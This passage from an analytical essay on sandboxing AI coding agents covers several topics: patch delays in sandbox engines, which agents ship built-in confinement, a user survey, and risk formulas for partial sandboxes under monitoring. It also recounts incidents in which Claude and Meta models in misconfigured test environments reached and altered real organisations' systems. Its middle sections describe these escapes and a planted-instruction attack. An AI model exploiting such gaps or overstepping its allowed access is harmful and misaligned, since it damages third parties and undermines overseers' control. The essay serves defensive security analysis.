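The 471-day figure for arrakis overstates the danger in a different way. It is the age of the Cloud Hypervisor version that arrakis used, not how long arrakis had been exposed to a published flaw. Cloud Hypervisor put out 12 releases in that period, and two of them fixed serious vulnerabilities, one a leak of host data and the other a possible escape. When the study ended, arrakis had gone at least 90 days without the fix for the leak and at least a week without the fix for the possible escape. Self-hosted e2b had gone at least 44 days without the fix for Firecracker's flaw in an optional device setting.

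These shorter periods are a better guide to containment, because once a flaw is public an agent no longer has to discover it. The models in SandboxEscapeBench were already good at exploiting known weaknesses. The age of the version still matters as a warning about future flaws. Arrakis's installation script specifies a single version of Cloud Hypervisor, and the project has no automatic process for updating it, so Arrakis will also stay exposed to the next flaw until someone updates the version by hand.

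A sandbox with a stronger design doesn't necessarily get security fixes sooner. Daytona had the weakest isolation in the study, but its default installation included every published runc fix. An operator who installed runc from Ubuntu's archive instead of following Daytona's instructions would have missed the fixes for three escape flaws, which Ubuntu had declined to backport as "too intrusive". For four recent flaws in gVisor, the project released the fix between 165 and 458 days before the public vulnerability entry appeared, so users who kept up with releases were protected before the announcement. Customers of e2b's hosted service can't see which version they are running.

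### Optional, absent or unused

Many coding agents run at or near the floor because nothing confines them by default. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026. Ten are used for software work, and the other, OpenClaw, is a more general assistant.

| How the agent's commands are confined | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
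| Operating-system sandbox that the user has to turn on | Claude Code |
| Container or other environment that the user selects | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| No sandbox built in | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

The table shows what each product includes, which may differ from what is running on a given laptop. Hermes, for example, can send its commands to a container or a remote machine, but commands it runs locally have no operating-system sandbox.

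Project size only partly explains why some agents lack a built-in sandbox. A sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, which gives small projects a reason to leave it out, but Hermes has about 642,000 lines and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither includes an operating-system sandbox. Hermes focuses on scanning files for planted instructions and blocking dangerous commands. OpenCode analyses the structure of each command to determine whether to ask the user. Neither approach limits what a program does after it starts.

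People don't always use the sandboxes available to them. In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 were running one, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort (they could give more than one reason). Six of the 7 who had stopped also said the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

The real share of current users could be higher or lower than 38%. Seven of the people who had "never" used a sandbox also said the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some may have been using a sandbox without counting it. Including all seven would raise the share to 49%. But a third of the sample worked in cybersecurity, and Prasakis thinks use among ordinary developers is probably well below 38%.

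The complaints suggest that setup is a bigger obstacle than speed. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked having to recreate their tools and logins, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow. Prasakis designed his own product, SideKernel, around these complaints, so he has an interest in them. They are still plausible, because a bug-fixing agent needs the project's files, its packages and a way to run the web application, and a new sandbox contains none of them.

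### Test environments that were online by mistake

A careful design doesn't help if the sandbox that runs differs from it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for models that had reached the internet during tests. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models' instructions said the environment was simulated and had no internet access. But a mistake in the setup of outside companies' test environments had left a connection open.

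Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. That isn't an escape rate for the sandbox, because the models weren't trying to get out and many of the runs may have had no open connection. But the incidents show that a rare failure becomes likely when a company runs enough tests.

Anthropic writes that these runs lacked the classifiers and monitoring it usually adds when it releases a model, though the models still had their safety training. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, which had worked with it on the evaluations. Anthropic acted quickly once the review began, but Fortune (2026) reports that it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

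Meta confirmed a similar case in August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

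Both laboratories have a reason to emphasize a contractor's part in the failure, though they could have tested the connection themselves. It is unclear whether the same error caused both cases. But when several laboratories use one supplier, a single mistake can weaken all their sandboxes, so separate test environments give less protection than they seem to.

In the formula, the network limit was intended to be close to the ceiling but was actually at the floor. This may even have been worse than having no sandbox, because a model that believes every system it can reach is part of an exercise has less reason to hold back than one that knows it is on the real internet. If the actual risk rises above the floor, the share becomes negative.

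Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* points out that these incidents were different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's models went through an opening that people had left by accident and then used ordinary methods, such as guessing weak credentials. The easiest defence against accidental openings is a small program that tries to contact an outside server from inside the sandbox before each run and cancels the run if it succeeds. Reading the settings isn't enough, because the mistake may be somewhere else in the network. This test would have caught an open connection, but not an escape through a flaw in a permitted service such as Artifactory.

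In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal testing standards and containment requirements. Such requirements would have to cover the environment as it runs, because the environments in these incidents might have met a rule that required only a written design.

### The case for a partial sandbox

A sandbox that scores below the ceiling can still be useful. For example, a simple kernel rule works as well as the best sandbox at stopping an agent from deleting the developer's home directory by mistake. A sandbox with an overall score of 51% can protect completely against some harms, often including accidents, and not at all against others.

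Partial limits also stop many simple attacks. Someone who plants an instruction in a bug report has to decide in advance where the agent should send the stolen keys. If the allowlist doesn't include that address, the attack fails, and the attacker may never find out why. The developer faces perhaps one or two such attempts, so the top row of the table describes her position fairly well. A company with a thousand developers is worse off, because the same attacker can target all of them and needs only one success.

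A weaker sandbox may also do more good overall if more people use it. With the same invented risks, we can compare a sandbox at the ceiling that 38% of developers run with a partial one that they all run. At one attempt per developer, the stronger sandbox achieves 38% of the possible reduction in risk across the whole group, and the partial one achieves 51%. At 100 attempts per developer, the stronger sandbox still achieves 38%, but the partial one achieves only 0.7%. Wide use is therefore a good argument for a weaker sandbox against accidents and one-off attacks, but not against an agent that keeps trying.

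SideKernel makes this kind of trade openly. It runs the agent in a microVM but automatically gives it access to the current folder, so the agent can change or destroy anything there. It also makes any port the agent opens available on the laptop, which Prasakis lists as a risk because a malicious agent could use it to offer the user a harmful service. The user can block all internet access except the connection to the model, but can't yet allow a chosen list of sites. SideKernel is a clear gain for a developer who would otherwise use no sandbox, but it offers much less to someone mainly worried that the agent will send out the source code.

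Monitoring can make a partial sandbox worth more, because it limits how many attempts the agent gets. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads somebody to stop the agent for good. The agent then escapes before anyone stops it with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If d is 20%, this gives 36% with no sandbox, 21% with the partial sandbox and 0.5% at the ceiling, even if the agent would keep trying forever unless stopped. The partial sandbox therefore achieves 42% of the reduction possible at the ceiling, compared with 0.7% for 100 unwatched attempts. The calculation assumes that monitoring works equally well in all three cases and that somebody acts on the alarm. Neither assumption is safe, because AISI took three days to notice its agents' activity and OpenAI let a test continue after an alert.

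Cost doesn't justify every gap in a partial sandbox. Some missing protections take little effort to add, such as a connection test before each run, automatic engine updates or Daytona's process limit. A team that accepts a partial sandbox because the best is too expensive should first check whether it has left out protections like these.

### What people do once it is called a sandbox

A developer who believes that a sandbox has made her agent safe will probably use the agent differently. She may stop reading its commands, leave it running overnight or give it a token she would otherwise have withheld. The partial sandbox in the example halves the risk of each attempt, so doubling the number of attempts cancels the benefit. If the number triples, she can expect 50% more successful attempts than if she had never installed the sandbox. A sandbox at the ceiling cuts the risk of each attempt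 a hundredfold, so the number of attempts would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel its benefit.

Removing permission prompts is probably the smaller part of this danger. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. If that figure holds in ordinary work, removing the prompts would let about 16% more dangerous commands through, and a sandbox that halves the risk would more than offset that increase. Longer runs and wider access are harder to offset. For example, a kernel rule that protects the laptop doesn't protect a production database once the agent has the password.

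Some products make this exchange automatically. Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands when the agent runs in a container, but restores them if the container shares a folder with the host. Skipping the checks is reasonable for commands that could damage the host, but a container doesn't stop a command from deleting branches on a remote server.

A feature called a "sandbox" may also provide little or no containment. In OpenCode's source code, the word refers to worktrees, separate working copies of a project. They keep two agents from overwriting each other's edits but don't limit what either agent can read or contact.

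Pi's developers give this danger as a reason for not building in a sandbox. They write in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." Users can add a sandbox as an extension, but without one, Pi's tools run with all the user's permissions.

The warning is fair, but leaving the sandbox out leaves most users unprotected, even against accidents that a simple rule would stop. A more precise label would address the same problem with less loss of protection. It could state that the sandbox blocks writes outside the project folder, leaves the network open and hasn't been tested against an agent trying to escape. The developer could then let the agent edit files unattended and still refuse to give it the production password.
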